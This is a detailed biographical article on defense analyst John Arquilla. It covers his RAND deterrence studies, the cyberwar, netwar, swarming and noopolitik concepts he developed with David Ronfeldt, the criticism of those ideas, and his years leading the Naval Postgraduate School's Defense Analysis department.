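# John Arquilla: from RAND analyst to Naval Postgraduate School strategist

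## Education, first career and early work at RAND, to 1993

John Arquilla (born 1954) is an American defense analyst who, with the RAND researcher David Ronfeldt, introduced the ideas of cyberwar and netwar in the 1990s. They used "cyberwar" to mean military operations conducted on information-related principles, which covers much more than computer hacking. They used "netwar" to mean society-wide conflict, mostly short of war, that networked groups wage over what people know or believe. They also wrote about swarming, in which small, dispersed units converge on a target from many directions, strike and disperse again. Arquilla taught for almost three decades at the Naval Postgraduate School (NPS), headed its Defense Analysis department from 2011 to 2019 and is now distinguished professor emeritus.

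RAND is a nonprofit American research organization that does much of its work for the Department of Defense. The Naval Postgraduate School (NPS), in Monterey, California, is the US Navy's graduate university, and most of its students are serving officers. Much of Arquilla's writing at both places is about doctrine, a military's established teaching on how its forces should fight.

### Business, the Coast Guard Reserve and Stanford

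Arquilla came to defense analysis in his thirties. According to his Encyclopedia.com entry, *Arquilla, John 1954–*, he was born in Oak Park, Illinois, and earned a BA from Rosary College in 1975. He then worked until 1987 as an executive dealing in surety bonds, which guarantee compensation if a contractor fails to finish a job. He also served in the US Coast Guard Reserve from 1981 to 1987.

Arquilla then studied at Stanford University, where he earned an MA in 1989 and a PhD in 1991. The Naval Postgraduate School's *John Arquilla, Professor and Director, Biography* (2011) lists his field as international relations. His dissertation, *Theory of Interstate War*, dealt with why states start wars against opponents who can beat them, a subject that runs through everything he published in the next two years.

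Sources disagree about when Arquilla began at RAND. The Encyclopedia.com entry lists him as a consulting analyst there from 1990, while other biographical summaries give 1989. He was still a doctoral student in both years. In the same entry, he says the writer who influenced him most was Ivan Bloch, who predicted the attritional slaughter of the First World War some fifteen years in advance. Bloch was a banker, and Arquilla, himself a former bond executive, says the experts dismissed Bloch because he was not a soldier.

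### Two pictures of Saddam Hussein

Before Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, American intelligence had relied on a single "best estimate" of how Saddam Hussein saw his situation. Arquilla's first RAND publications, written with the strategist Paul Davis, sought to correct this practice. In *Thinking About Opponent Behavior in Crisis and Conflict* (1991), Davis and Arquilla proposed that analysts build at least two models of an opponent and keep both in use until the decision. They distinguished this from appointing a devil's advocate, a familiar device they considered often ineffective. The second model would be a fixed part of the procedure, so nobody could listen to it politely and then ignore it.

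An analyst using the technique lists the options open to the foreign leader and, for each one, judges the most likely outcome, the best case and the worst case as that leader would see them, on a scale from Very Bad to Very Good. The analyst then gives each option an overall rating and repeats the exercise for a leader with a different temperament. In an illustration that Davis (1997) published in *Protecting Weak and Medium-Strength States*, two versions of the same leader, given identical facts, weigh a full-scale invasion. Both see that it could end very well or very badly. The cautious one thinks the likely outcome is Bad and settles for bargaining, which he rates Marginal. The ambitious one thinks the likely outcome is Good, finds bargaining intolerable, and invades.

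This drew on prospect theory, the finding of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky that people take bigger gambles when they think they are losing. Davis and Arquilla likewise assumed that the more a leader resents his present position and where it is heading, the more risk he will accept, even to an unreasonable degree.

The second study of 1991, *Deterring or Coercing Opponents in Crisis*, which Davis and Arquilla wrote for the Joint Staff, applied the method to Saddam. It used paired diagrams to show how he might have understood Iraq's economic troubles in mid-1990. The first followed the intelligence community's view and connected Iraq's finances to oil prices, Kuwaiti production, war debts and American trade restrictions. The second added a belief that the United States and the Gulf monarchies were squeezing Iraq on purpose, and Saddam's sense that a poor Iraq would deny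 him his place as a great man of history. A ruler who thinks this way has much stronger reasons to attack. Saddam also had little reason to fear the consequences. By Davis's account, the American warnings consisted of diplomatic messages of varying firmness and a very small military exercise, with no preparation for large operations.

Davis conceded that the team started after the invasion and so "had no trouble constructing a model to explain it." He also wrote that the models predicted Saddam's behavior through February 1991, in particular his failure to make the partial withdrawal from Kuwait that American strategists feared. That is a better test of the method than explaining the invasion, but it covers one leader over a few months, and Davis, the lead author, judged the result himself.

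It is also unclear whether better modeling would have changed anything. Analysts at CNA, a research organization that works largely for the US Navy, wrote in 1995 that it was difficult to imagine any American action that would have deterred the invasion. Davis and Arquilla were more hopeful, but they thought that sending forces to the region in July 1990 might have provoked a quarrel with the Gulf states that Washington wanted to protect.

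### Why weaker states attack

One crisis was not enough to support a general theory, so the two looked for others. Arquilla and Davis (1992), in *Extended Deterrence, Compellence and the "Old World Order"*, examined extended deterrence, the attempt to prevent an attack on somebody else. (Compellence means making an aggressor stop or give back what he took.) They wrote that the United States had practiced extended deterrence since the Monroe Doctrine of 1823 "with a very spotty record of success," and they wanted to know why it failed so often against countries far weaker than the protector.

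They chose four crises in which an attack should have been least likely, because the distant protector was so much stronger overall:

| Crisis | Aggressor's leader | Protector | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panama, 1903 | José Manuel Marroquín of Colombia | United States | Colombia failed to retake Panama |
| Ethiopia, 1935 | Benito Mussolini | Britain, with the League of Nations | Italy conquered Ethiopia |
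| South Korea, 1950 | Kim Il Sung | United States | War; the South survived |
| Quemoy and Matsu, 1958 | Mao Zedong | United States | China ended its blockade and bombardment |

The protectors often misread the man they faced. In 1935 Britain took Mussolini for an opportunist and Hitler for the visionary behind him. Arquilla and Davis thought nearly the reverse was true, since Mussolini wanted a new Roman Empire and Hitler's aims were then far more modest. Washington made a similar mistake about Kim. The Americans prepared for the worse possibility only over Quemoy, where they were unsure what Mao wanted. When China added a blockade to its shelling, the United States sent two carriers to reinforce the Seventh Fleet, and Mao backed down. This was the only one of the four cases in which pressure worked before a major war.

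In all four cases the attacker had the stronger forces on the spot, regardless of the global balance. He also controlled the timing and, at first, could usually back out if the reaction was too strong. He discounted sea power as well, an instance of what Arquilla's dissertation had called "analytic bias": a leader gives too much weight to the kinds of force he knows, which for most rulers means armies, and too little to blockade, naval bombardment and the transport of troops by sea. The best evidence for this bias came from outside the four cases, in Saddam's public statement that he was "not one to be intimidated by navies." The paper acknowledged that its historical crises offered no equally direct evidence.

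The psychological explanation worked less well. Prospect theory fitted Marroquín, who had lost Panama and was gambling to get it back. But under the theory, Mussolini, Kim and Mao should have been cautious, because each thought he was doing well, and they all attacked anyway. Arquilla and Davis acknowledged this and turned to other causes, including a visionary temperament and the backing of a great power.

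That last cause, great-power sponsorship, conflicts with their own method. They borrowed John Stuart Mill's rule that when several cases share an outcome, a factor present in only some of them cannot be the cause. Colombia had no great-power sponsor, so the rule excludes sponsorship, yet they kept it among the main findings. A larger difficulty is that all four cases are failures of deterrence. Without successes for comparison, one cannot tell whether a local advantage in troops leads to attack or is simply common. They knew that successes are hard to find, since a deterred attack leaves little trace, and they did not present their four crises as a representative sample. The study is better read as a set of suggestive histories than as the demonstration of "general validity" they intended.

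The authors advised senior officials to get used to keeping rival models of an opponent in mind, perhaps through war games. Officials should also give unmistakable warnings and have credible military options ready early, alongside diplomacy and sanctions, instead of saving them for last. To shorten the delay in reaching distant places, the authors suggested storing equipment at sea near likely trouble spots and building a light, mobile force strong in antitank weapons. They rejected the easy alternative of treating every opponent as a conqueror, because voters and allies would not put up with a military threat in every crisis.

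Arquilla made the argument about sea power at book length the same year, in *Dubious Battles* (1992). According to the publisher's summary, leaders start wars they are destined to lose because they imperfectly understand wars between land and sea powers. The examples run from Louis XIV to Saddam. The book challenged explanations that attribute such defeats to "balancing", in which other states ally against whoever threatens them. Balancing explains why the aggressor loses, but it does less to explain why he failed to foresee his defeat, which was Arquilla's subject. The book relies partly on counts of wars, with appendices that classify decisive interstate wars from 1815 to 1980 and list those fought overseas.

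### Desert Storm and the turn to information

While this work was under way, Arquilla also had a small part in the Gulf War. He was one of several RAND analysts assigned to General Norman Schwarzkopf, who led US Central Command and directed Operation Desert Storm, the campaign of January and February 1991 that drove Iraq out of Kuwait. Most of what is known about Arquilla's role comes from his own account.

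His fullest description comes from a March 2003 interview with the PBS documentary series Frontline, *john arquilla* (2003). He said he had come to the subject as "a bombs and bullets guy" who knew little about computers. At Central Command he realized that the biggest American advantages came from what his side knew and the Iraqis did not. His example was JSTARS, an airborne radar that tracks ground vehicles over a wide area. He recalled that "on the spot, we cobbled together" the system, and that it showed where the enemy was and how to strike him.

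Arquilla made a larger claim eighteen years later in the preface to *Bitskrieg* (2021). He promised "first-time revelations" about several episodes, including how an information advantage over Saddam let Schwarzkopf choose the "left hook," the central maneuver of the ground war. The main American force moved far to the west and swept through the desert around the Iraqi defenses in Kuwait instead of attacking them head-on.

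The general history of the campaign only partly supports this account. JSTARS was an Army and Air Force program of the 1980s, still in development when Iraq invaded Kuwait. Two test aircraft went to Saudi Arabia in January 1991 and flew combat missions throughout the war. "Cobbled together" fairly describes that hurried deployment, but not the radar's origin, and it is unclear from Arquilla's "we" what part he played himself.

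The dates also rule out the radar aircraft as the reason Schwarzkopf chose the left hook, though the aircraft may have helped it succeed. His planning staff developed this western sweep in the autumn of 1990, and he presented it to his commanders in mid-November, shortly after President George H. W. Bush had ordered a second Army corps to the Gulf. The radar aircraft arrived two months later. Arquilla's broader point holds up better. Coalition air power kept Iraqi reconnaissance aircraft out of the sky, so two corps could shift west without Baghdad grasping what was happening, and this advantage in knowledge made the maneuver much safer. But the maneuver was possible only because of the extra corps, and leaving out the troops overstates the role of information.

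Others have exaggerated his role further. In 2003 the security blog TaoSecurity, in *PBS Frontline Program on "Cyberwar"*, cited a press article that credited Arquilla with helping to develop "offensive cyber weapons" used in the Gulf War, Kosovo and Afghanistan. The blogger objected that JSTARS was hardly an offensive cyber weapon. Arquilla himself was more modest, telling FRONTLINE that the "cyber" side of the Gulf War had much to do with how the Americans managed their own information. The only acts against Iraqi systems he would acknowledge were bombing communications and dropping foil strips to disrupt electric power.

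The Gulf War made such an impression partly because of the scale of the victory. Some 795,000 coalition troops defeated an army of hundreds of thousands in under six weeks and lost about 240 dead, fewer than one in 3,000. Every published forecast of coalition deaths had been far too high. By the middle of the decade many American officers and analysts saw the war as the start of a technical revolution in military affairs, and JSTARS as some of the first evidence of it.

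Arquilla shared the admiration but worried that the coalition's reliance on information also made it vulnerable. Much of what it did, he told FRONTLINE, "could have been held hostage" to the disruption of any of its information systems. He said it was a "baby step" from there to imagining the same thing happening to a whole society. His deterrence studies had examined rulers who failed to see the strength of a distant opponent. Now he was looking at a weakness in that strength, and by 1993, when he began teaching in Monterey, he and Ronfeldt had built a theory of war around it in "Cyberwar Is Coming!"

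## The studies with David Ronfeldt, 1993–2020

David Ronfeldt (born 1941) is an American researcher with a Stanford doctorate who spent decades at RAND studying how information technology changes societies and governments. In 1992 he published "Cyberocracy Is Coming," about government shaped by information technology. His first joint article with Arquilla had a similar title.

### "Cyberwar Is Coming!"

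That article appeared in the journal *Comparative Strategy* in 1993. Arquilla and Ronfeldt used cyberwar's "information-related principles" to mean learning as much as possible about the enemy while keeping him ignorant of one's own side. The phrase also covered damaging whatever he relied on to understand his situation, including where his units were, what they could do, and which threat to meet first. Hacking could do some of this, but so could bombing a radar station or deceiving a general. They hoped an army with such an advantage could win with fewer troops and less equipment.

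Arquilla and Ronfeldt defined netwar as "information-related conflict at a grand level between nations or societies." Its methods included propaganda, diplomacy, tampering with databases, and helping dissidents organize over computer networks.

The main historical example was the Mongols' conquest in the early thirteenth century of Khwarizm, an empire in Central Asia and Persia with much larger armies. Mounted messengers, the Arrow Riders, carried news between Mongol columns that were often hundreds of miles apart, so each commander knew roughly where the enemy and the other columns were. The defenders had scattered their troops among garrisons and lacked comparable information. Arquilla and Ronfeldt returned to the Mongols in *Swarming and the Future of Conflict* (2000), attributing their conquests largely to the speed of these riders and to the khans' willingness to let subordinates act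 on their own.

The Mongols had other advantages, which makes it hard to say how far information contributed to their victories. They were superb mounted archers. In *Swarming on the Battlefield*, a companion RAND study, Sean Edwards (2000) attributed their success against strongholds to Chinese siege engineers and the calculated use of terror.

Arquilla and Ronfeldt drew a rule about command from the Mongols. An army should push decisions down to the people closest to the fighting, but also give its leaders "topsight," the computer scientist David Gelernter's term for a central view of the whole. Units that act freely without a common picture can waste their effort on minor targets, while a general who sees the whole campaign may be tempted to direct everything. Arquilla and Ronfeldt thought the real gains came from combining local decision-making with topsight.

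They also rejected the fully automated battlefield, in which computers and robots would do the fighting. They wanted machines to extend what soldiers could do, with people still in charge. They compared their approach to blitzkrieg, the German method of 1940 that combined tanks, aircraft and radio. Other armies also had tanks and aircraft, but the Germans gained their advantage by organizing them differently.

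### Who coined "cyberwar"?

Arquilla did not coin the word "cyberwar." The 1993 article cites a 1992 use of it by Eric Arnett. Still, Arquilla often gets the credit for inventing cyberwar. The Dish's *Stop Worrying About Cyber Warfare?* (2012), for example, introduced him as the man "who invented the concept."

In the Berggruen Institute's *The Cyber Age Demands a New Understanding of War*, James Der Derian, a scholar of international security, traced the word further back, to a 1987 issue of the magazine *Omni*. An anonymous editor put "cyberwar" in the title of an article about robotic warfare whose author, Owen Davies, never used the word. Der Derian then used it in a 1991 conference paper on the Gulf War, and defined it as a "technologically generated, televisually linked and strategically gamed form of violence." He has a stake in this history, since it makes him the first to define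 the term, and he may have missed other uses. But any one of these dates shows that the word was not coined in 1993.

Arquilla and Ronfeldt have a better claim to the companion term, "netwar." In *The Advent of Netwar (Revisited)* (2001), they recalled that in 1992 they were already writing about cyberwar and wanted a parallel word for less military conflict: "The term we coined was netwar." The language site World Wide Words credits the term to Ronfeldt alone and dates it to 1993.

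Arquilla and Ronfeldt added a military meaning to "cyberwar", using it for a proposal about how armed forces should organize, command and fight. *Omni* had earlier applied the word to robots, and Der Derian had applied it to war as a televised simulation.

### Netwar: networks against hierarchies

Arquilla and Ronfeldt changed their definition of netwar after 1993. They had originally defined it by its target, a society's beliefs. *The Advent Of Netwar* (1996) defined it mainly by how the combatants were organized: netwar was now conflict and crime, short of war, among people who worked in sprawling "leaderless" networks. A ministry running a propaganda campaign on its own could wage netwar under the first definition but hardly under the second. Arquilla and Ronfeldt later wrote that they had always emphasized organization. Although the definition did change, their claim is partly fair, because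 they had already argued in their 1993 article that the information revolution favored networks.

A hierarchy passes orders down and reports up. Networks come in several shapes. In a chain, such as a smuggling route, a message has to pass through everyone in between. In a hub, everyone communicates through one central member. In an "all-channel" network, which interested Arquilla and Ronfeldt most, everyone can reach everyone else directly. This form also needs the most links, forty-five for ten groups, compared with nine for a chain or a hub. Cheap telephones, fax machines and email made that many links affordable for people without a state's resources.

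Arquilla and Ronfeldt did not think technology was sufficient for a network, or even strictly necessary. The Somali warlord Mohamed Farah Aidid kept control of his forces with runners and drum codes while American troops hunted him. A network does need shared aims, so that its members know what to do without waiting for orders. An opponent then has no headquarters to destroy, and arresting one leader may change little. Governments also divide work among agencies, so a network that is partly criminal, partly political and partly foreign may not clearly be the responsibility of the police, the army or the diplomats.

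The Zapatista movement in Mexico was their most developed case. In January 1994 the Zapatista National Liberation Army, a mostly indigenous guerrilla force, seized several towns in the southern state of Chiapas. The stronger Mexican army soon drove it out. But Mexican and foreign groups working on human rights, the environment, development and democracy took up the cause. They coordinated partly over the Internet and pressed the government to stop fighting and negotiate. There were enough groups that at least one could respond to any issue that came up. Arquilla and Ronfeldt wrote that this loose coalition kept the government and army on the defensive for several years through "aggressive but peaceful information operations."

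In 1999 the Zapatistas' spokesman, Subcomandante Marcos, said that netwar described his movement, and in 2000 the Mexican high command expressed admiration for the concept. Both sides had read RAND's study of the case and may simply have liked its vocabulary, so their agreement is weak evidence that the study was right.

Arquilla and Ronfeldt concluded from such cases that hierarchies have difficulty fighting networks and that "it takes networks to fight networks." They wanted governments to keep their hierarchies but have agencies share intelligence and work across jurisdictions, with enough central authority to make them do it.

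Their evidence was a list of ten prominent netwars between 1994 and 2000. They counted five substantial successes, among them the Colombian-style drug cartels, East Timor's independence campaign and the 1999 protests that shut down the opening of the World Trade Organization's meeting in Seattle. Three more, including the Zapatistas, had limited success. Burma's democracy movement seemed to be failing, and the Chechens had lost their second war with Russia.

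This record is weaker than it looks. Arquilla and Ronfeldt picked conflicts that had made the front pages, and networks that fail early rarely get there. They also assigned the grades themselves, and some are puzzling. They call the campaign to ban landmines "unusually successful" but grade it only a limited success. The two Chechen wars are the most informative comparison. Chechen fighters relied on networks in both, but they won in 1996 and were losing by 2000, in Arquilla and Ronfeldt's view because the Russians had learned from their defeat. Network organization alone therefore cannot have decided the outcome. Arquilla and Ronfeldt accepted something close to this, warning readers not to oversell netwar as an earlier generation had oversold guerrilla war.

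### Noopolitik

Arquilla and Ronfeldt argued that the importance of networks and beliefs required changes in diplomacy as well as defense. *In Athena's Camp* (1997) said that Mars, the brute-force god of war, should give way to Athena, the armed goddess of wisdom. *The Emergence of Noopolitik* (1999) developed this idea into a proposal for American foreign policy.

The name "noopolitik" comes from the noosphere, the French priest and paleontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin's term for a layer of shared thought surrounding the earth. It also plays on realpolitik, statecraft based on power and material interest, whereas noopolitik works through ideas, values and shared knowledge. Arquilla and Ronfeldt wanted Washington to spread its ideas about freedom and to cooperate with nongovernmental organizations, many of which were already using networks to increase their influence. They also called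 for "guarded openness", meaning that the United States should share ideas generously but be careful about sharing its most advanced information technology.

Twenty-one years later they revisited the proposal in *Whose Story Wins* (2020). Realpolitik, they argued, is decided by whose military or economy wins, and noopolitik by whose story wins. By then America's adversaries were using the method most energetically, in what Arquilla and Ronfeldt called its dark forms, such as deception and narratives designed as weapons. They urged the United States to compete, and suggested that it could build international support around the "global commons," the oceans and other areas outside any country's jurisdiction.

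The later study partly vindicates the earlier one, since governments do fight over stories. But it also shows that noopolitik doesn't require openness or human rights, to which Arquilla and Ronfeldt had tied it closely in 1999. The theory is also difficult to test, because it is much harder to tell who has won a contest of stories than who holds a town.

### Swarming

By 2000 Arquilla and Ronfeldt had a theory of organization and a theory of statecraft, but they had not said how a networked army should actually fight. Their answer was swarming, which they presented as the latest of four forms of battle. Each form made heavier demands on communication than the one before:

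| Form | How it works | What it needs | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melee | Everyone fights whoever is nearest | Eyes, ears and shouting | German tribes against Rome; First World War dogfights |
| Massing | Close formations attack in waves | Written orders, signals, drill | Greek phalanxes; 17th-century lines of warships |
| Maneuver | Mobile units concentrate against a weak point | Telegraph and radio | Blitzkrieg; Desert Storm |
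| Swarming | Scattered units strike from all sides, then disperse | Fast links among all units | Mongol cavalry; British fighters in 1940 |

The older forms of fighting do not disappear. A swarm that attacks at close range may look like a melee to its victims, and Arquilla and Ronfeldt admitted that it might come close to being one.

Arquilla and Ronfeldt proposed a basic unit for land forces called a pod, with 40 to 45 soldiers in ten light vehicles. Three pods would make a cluster. They saw little need for battalions, brigades, divisions or corps, which exist to deliver mass along a front. They estimated that a cluster could defeat a conventional battalion of 750 to 900 soldiers, and that ten clusters could defeat a division.

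A footnote gives the basis for the division estimate. An armored division has 250 to 300 tanks, ten clusters have 300 light vehicles, and Arquilla and Ronfeldt assumed that one light vehicle in a swarm is worth one tank. That is very nearly what they needed to prove, so the figures are not a finding. They called the estimate rough, asked for experiments, and noted that it left out air and missile support, which would help the swarm.

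They covered the drawbacks more thoroughly. Spreading units over a wide area would make it harder to supply them and evacuate the wounded. Too much information could paralyze a unit, as could too little. Their example was General d'Erlon's French corps, which received conflicting orders two days before Waterloo and spent the afternoon marching between two battles without fighting in either. They also expected a swarm to struggle against guerrillas whom the population fed and hid.

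The greatest danger was losing communications. A pod without radios would be about forty people on their own, and the enemy could destroy such groups one at a time, whereas a conventional division without radios would still be a large body of troops. Jamming, microwave weapons or a high-altitude nuclear explosion could cut communications. Arquilla and Ronfeldt suggested protected equipment, spare radios in lead-lined boxes and a rehearsed plan for "fighting blind," such as falling back to agreed positions. But protection would use up some of the savings from buying ordinary commercial equipment, which they had counted on to make swarming feasible.

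Edwards tested swarming against the historical record in a study for the same project, which Arquilla and Ronfeldt directed. He examined ten conflicts between a swarming and a non-swarming force, from Alexander the Great's campaign against the Scythians in 329 BC to the fighting in Mogadishu in 1993. Swarmers did well when they were hard to catch, knew more than the enemy about what was happening, and could strike from a distance. The first two seemed to matter more than the third.

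The swarming side lost at least three of Edwards's ten cases. Alexander used one unit as bait and trapped the horsemen who came for it. The crusaders survived a Turkish swarm at Dorylaeum in 1097 and won. In the Battle of the Atlantic, German U-boats depended on radio to gather around a convoy, and the Allies located them from their transmissions and read many of their messages. Arquilla and Ronfeldt worried about much the same danger. Edwards chose his cases for variety, so they can't be used to estimate how often swarming succeeds. He was more cautious than the project's directors. He noted that no major power had tried swarming on land in the age of mechanized war, and he recommended it for only part of the Army's light or medium forces, and only if field experiments went well.

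Swarming was already in use outside the military. Members of the Direct Action Network, which helped coordinate the Seattle protests, told one of the two men that it was central to their approach. The 2000 study also discussed al-Qaeda, which had bombed two American embassies in East Africa almost simultaneously in 1998. Writing a year before the September 11 attacks, Arquilla and Ronfeldt thought Osama bin Laden might be attempting "strategic swarming" but that his ability to mount operations of strategic significance seemed limited.

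The war that followed gave them their favorite modern example. *Swarming*, published in Aviation Week & Space Technology in 2003, said that "slightly more than 300" special forces soldiers, linked to each other and to attack aircraft, had quickly toppled the Taliban in the autumn of 2001. The Taliban did fall quickly, and small teams calling in accurate air strikes contributed a great deal. But the sentence leaves out the thousands of Afghan fighters who did most of the fighting on the ground. The Taliban also survived as an insurgency and retook Kabul in 2021. That does not refute swarming as a way to win battles, and it fits Arquilla and Ronfeldt's own warning about guerrillas with popular support.

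In the same article they complained that some people treated swarming as a specialty for autonomous machines. Interest in robot swarms has lasted, and a later article in War on the Rocks used their four forms of battle to consider how such swarms might fight.

### The objections of James Lewis and Thomas Rid

Cyberwar attracted the most criticism, largely because most people came to use the word for attacks on computers. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, called such attacks "weapons of mass annoyance" in a FRONTLINE interview (*james lewis*, 2003). He argued that bombing campaigns had shown how quickly countries repair their infrastructure, and that a hacker does less lasting damage than a bomb. India and Pakistan had attacked each other's computers during a real conflict without turning off any infrastructure or disrupting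 military activity. He considered espionage the greater risk.

Some of this is out of date. Lewis said in 2003 that thousands of attacks on American electricity companies had never caused a blackout, but in December 2015 hackers cut off power to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine. The power was back within hours, however, which is about what he would have predicted.

Lewis's argument weakens the 1993 idea less than it first seems to. He said that air strikes had forced the Serbs to negotiate in the Kosovo war of 1999, and that "information dominance" had made those strikes much more effective. He distinguished information dominance from attacks on computer networks, but Arquilla and Ronfeldt would have called its use in Kosovo cyberwar.

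The political scientist Thomas Rid objected to the term "cyberwar." He argued in *Foreign Policy* magazine, as quoted by Foreign Policy Blogs' *GailForce* (2012), that an act of war must be potentially violent, purposeful and political, and that no cyberattack had yet met that test. The Dish also quoted him as saying that no known cyberattack had killed anyone, and that without violence "war" becomes a metaphor, as in the war on obesity.

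Arquilla replied in the same March/April 2012 issue. According to Boing Boing's *What cyberwar is, and is not* (2012), he thought that disrupting an enemy's information systems in battle, as he and Ronfeldt had proposed, had become a reality. He distinguished this from attacking a country's infrastructure without first defeating its forces, and thought much of the talk about such attacks was hype. This is a good answer to Rid, because a cyberattack that blinds air defenses before a bombing raid is part of a violent act, and Rid's definition gives no reason to exclude it.

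Arquilla's example, the 2007 attacks on Estonia, was much weaker. The attacks, apparently the work of ethnic Russians angry about the removal of a Soviet war memorial, disrupted one of the world's most wired countries and cost it "many millions of euros." On an American scale, he wrote, the damage would reach hundreds of billions of dollars. The American economy was then roughly 650 times the size of Estonia's, so a loss of 50 million euros in Estonia would be equivalent to a little over 30 billion euros in the United States. His figure is right only if Estonia lost several hundred million euros. Nobody fought a battle in Estonia, so the example also belongs to the category that he himself had called overstated.

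By Arquilla and Ronfeldt's definitions, Estonia looks more like netwar, because scattered people with a shared grievance disrupted a society short of war. Fewer people remembered netwar than cyberwar. Brose (2015), an official in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, wrote that cyberwar had received great attention while netwar "languished," even as netwar became more important to global security.

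## Teaching, department leadership and government advice, 1992–2021

Arquilla wrote most of his studies with Ronfeldt while teaching at NPS, in a program he had helped start. He also advised the Pentagon in these years, but much less is known about that work, and most of what is known comes from him.

### The beginnings of the Defense Analysis program

The program grew out of conversations at RAND between Arquilla and Gordon McCormick. McCormick was studying insurgents in the Andes, while Arquilla was more interested in how technology would change the world. Arquilla described their talks in *John Arquilla, PhD*, an interview for the NPS Foundation, the charity that supports the school. They concluded that terrorists, insurgents and international criminals were about to become much more powerful, and McCormick wanted to build an educational program around the problem. The Navy agreed, partly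 because of the energy of William McRaven, a Navy SEAL who then held the rank of commander and was studying in Monterey.

Arquilla remembers these conversations as starting in the 1980s. He joined RAND in 1989 at the earliest, so if he is right, they started at the very end of the decade.

The Foundation says Arquilla, McCormick and McRaven founded the department in 1992. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Influential Theses* also gives 1992 as the program's first year. Arquilla began teaching in the special operations curriculum in 1993, according to a biographical note from about 2008. The two dates are compatible, since the founders could have set up the program some months before he taught in it. The name "department" came later, however. In 1999, McCormick signed *Military Innovation*, Air Force major Jon Giese's master's thesis in defense analysis, as chairman of the "Special Operations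 Academic Group."

McRaven's own thesis, *The Theory of Special Operations* (1993), became the program's best known. He argued that a small force can beat a larger one in a fortified position by reaching "relative superiority," the point at which it gains a decisive advantage, and then keeping that advantage. According to Small Wars Journal, he compared eight operations, from the German glider assault on the Belgian fort of Eben Emael in 1940 to the Israeli hostage rescue at Entebbe in 1976. CNA (2020) noted that the theory had drawn criticism but also prompted other authors to write their own. McRaven later commanded the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden.

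McRaven finished the thesis in the year Arquilla started teaching, so it is better evidence about the program than about Arquilla's influence. A better example of his influence is James Johnson's *Beyond Surprise* (1995), a thesis he supervised. Surprise is one of McRaven's six principles of special operations, and Johnson's subtitle includes the phrase "a cybernetic approach" to the subject. Arquilla traced "cyber" to the same Greek root as "cybernetic", a verb meaning to control or govern. The title is slight evidence, but it suggests that Arquilla's research had reached the classroom within two years of "Cyberwar Is Coming!"

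### What the officers studied

Arquilla told Military Times in 2021 that officers usually came to Monterey after ten to twelve years of service. By then they had enough experience to argue with their teachers, and they still had decades of command ahead of them. According to a 2002 biographical note, he taught them international political theory, the history of special operations, information-age conflict and the revolution in military affairs. He also published *From Troy to Entebbe* (1996), a book on special operations through the ages.

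The Foundation credits Arquilla with designing two curricula: Special Operations and Irregular Warfare, and Information Strategy and Political Warfare. He divides the department's history into three decades, and the first two correspond roughly to these curricula.

In its first decade, the department concentrated on irregular warfare and terrorist networks, which Arquilla believes helped prepare the military for the campaigns that followed the September 11 attacks. The faculty included strategists as well as an anthropologist, Anna Simons, who joined in 1998 and taught military advising and the anthropology of conflict. She had done fieldwork in Somalia and written a book about life in the Army's Special Forces.

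In the second decade the department studied what the information revolution meant for strategy, organization and doctrine. It developed the Defense Department's Information Operations Center for Research, and the Naval Postgraduate School's *An Interview with John Arquilla* (2008) names him as its director. Faculty and students also began to use network analysis, which maps who is connected to whom in an insurgent or terrorist group. Nancy Roberts, a professor of strategic management, co-founded a laboratory for this work in 2006. In a later article she and Sean Everton criticized analysts' "bias toward the center," the habit of concentrating on a network's best-connected members. Arquilla and Ronfeldt had similarly warned that arresting one leader of a netwar might change little.

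The third decade focused on design. Arquilla argued that the United States could no longer rely on outspending its rivals and would have to think more inventively. He used "design" to mean planning whole systems. A naval officer who wants to use a new weapon, for example, should also ask how to reorganize the ships that will carry it and how they should fight. He also wanted students to borrow good ideas from other countries and work out how to counter them. The department taught this in a curriculum called Applied Design for Innovation.

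Roberts deserves much of the credit for this part of the program. According to the Naval Postgraduate School's *Emeritus Faculty*, she directed the department's design program from 2010 to 2015, so it was running before Arquilla became head. She edited design studies for Norway's special operations forces and for the American special operations command in the Pacific. She and Arquilla wrote *The Design for Warfare* (2017), which the information operations center published.

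Arquilla was department head from 2011 to 2019, according to the Naval Postgraduate School's *Arquilla*. He retired from teaching in 2021. James Norket's *NPS Cybersecurity Expert Explores 'Weapons of Mass Disruption' in New Book*, a Navy press article of July 30, 2021, still called him Distinguished Professor. By September, Military Times called him professor emeritus, and he told the newspaper that he had "retired recently."

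### The outposts in Iraq

Arquilla thinks special operations forces served as a laboratory for the rest of the military, and his main example is Iraq. He told the Foundation that the Marines adopted some special operations methods, and that American forces moved from a few large bases to platoon-sized outposts of about forty soldiers, especially in the western province of Anbar. He said this approach managed to "reduce violence by about 90% in nine months," and that Iraq stayed peaceful until the Americans left at the end of 2011.

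The figure is roughly right for Anbar. General David Petraeus, the American commander in Iraq, told Congress in September 2007 that monthly attacks in the province had fallen from about 1,350 the previous October to a little over 200 in August, a drop of about 85% in ten months. Violence in Iraq as a whole took longer to fall that far.

It is much harder to show that the outposts were the cause. Sunni tribes in Anbar had begun to turn against al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2006. In 2007 President George W. Bush sent about 30,000 more troops, and that August the Shia cleric Muqtada al-Sadr told his militia to stop fighting. Stephen Biddle, Jeffrey Friedman and Jacob Shapiro compared these explanations in *Testing the Surge* (2012) and concluded that the reinforcements and the tribes' change of side had worked together, and that neither would have been enough alone. Outposts fit that explanation because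 soldiers who live among the population can protect people who switch sides, but this protection helps only if some people want to switch.

Arquilla considers the later campaign against the Islamic State a great success for small American teams, and he told Military Times that the Kurds had been "a tremendously reliable indigenous force." A similarly light presence failed in Afghanistan, and he said the department was studying why.

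### Kosovo and the "cyber weapons"

In the spring of 1999, NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days to force Serbian troops out of Kosovo. Arquilla told FRONTLINE that he had worked "for a little while" for John Hamre, then deputy secretary of defense. According to the biographical note from about 2008, he helped Hamre with "international information strategy" during the war. Neither account mentions a specific recommendation, so the effect of his advice can't be determined. The Carnegie Endowment's *Understanding Cyber Conflict* also describes him as a consultant to senior leaders in the war, but in a contributor's biography, which contributors usually supply themselves.

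Arquilla told FRONTLINE that "some means may have been used" by the United States to distort the picture that Serbian air defenses had of the sky. He also said the country had held back from other attacks, such as making money disappear, because it didn't want to make them an acceptable form of warfare.

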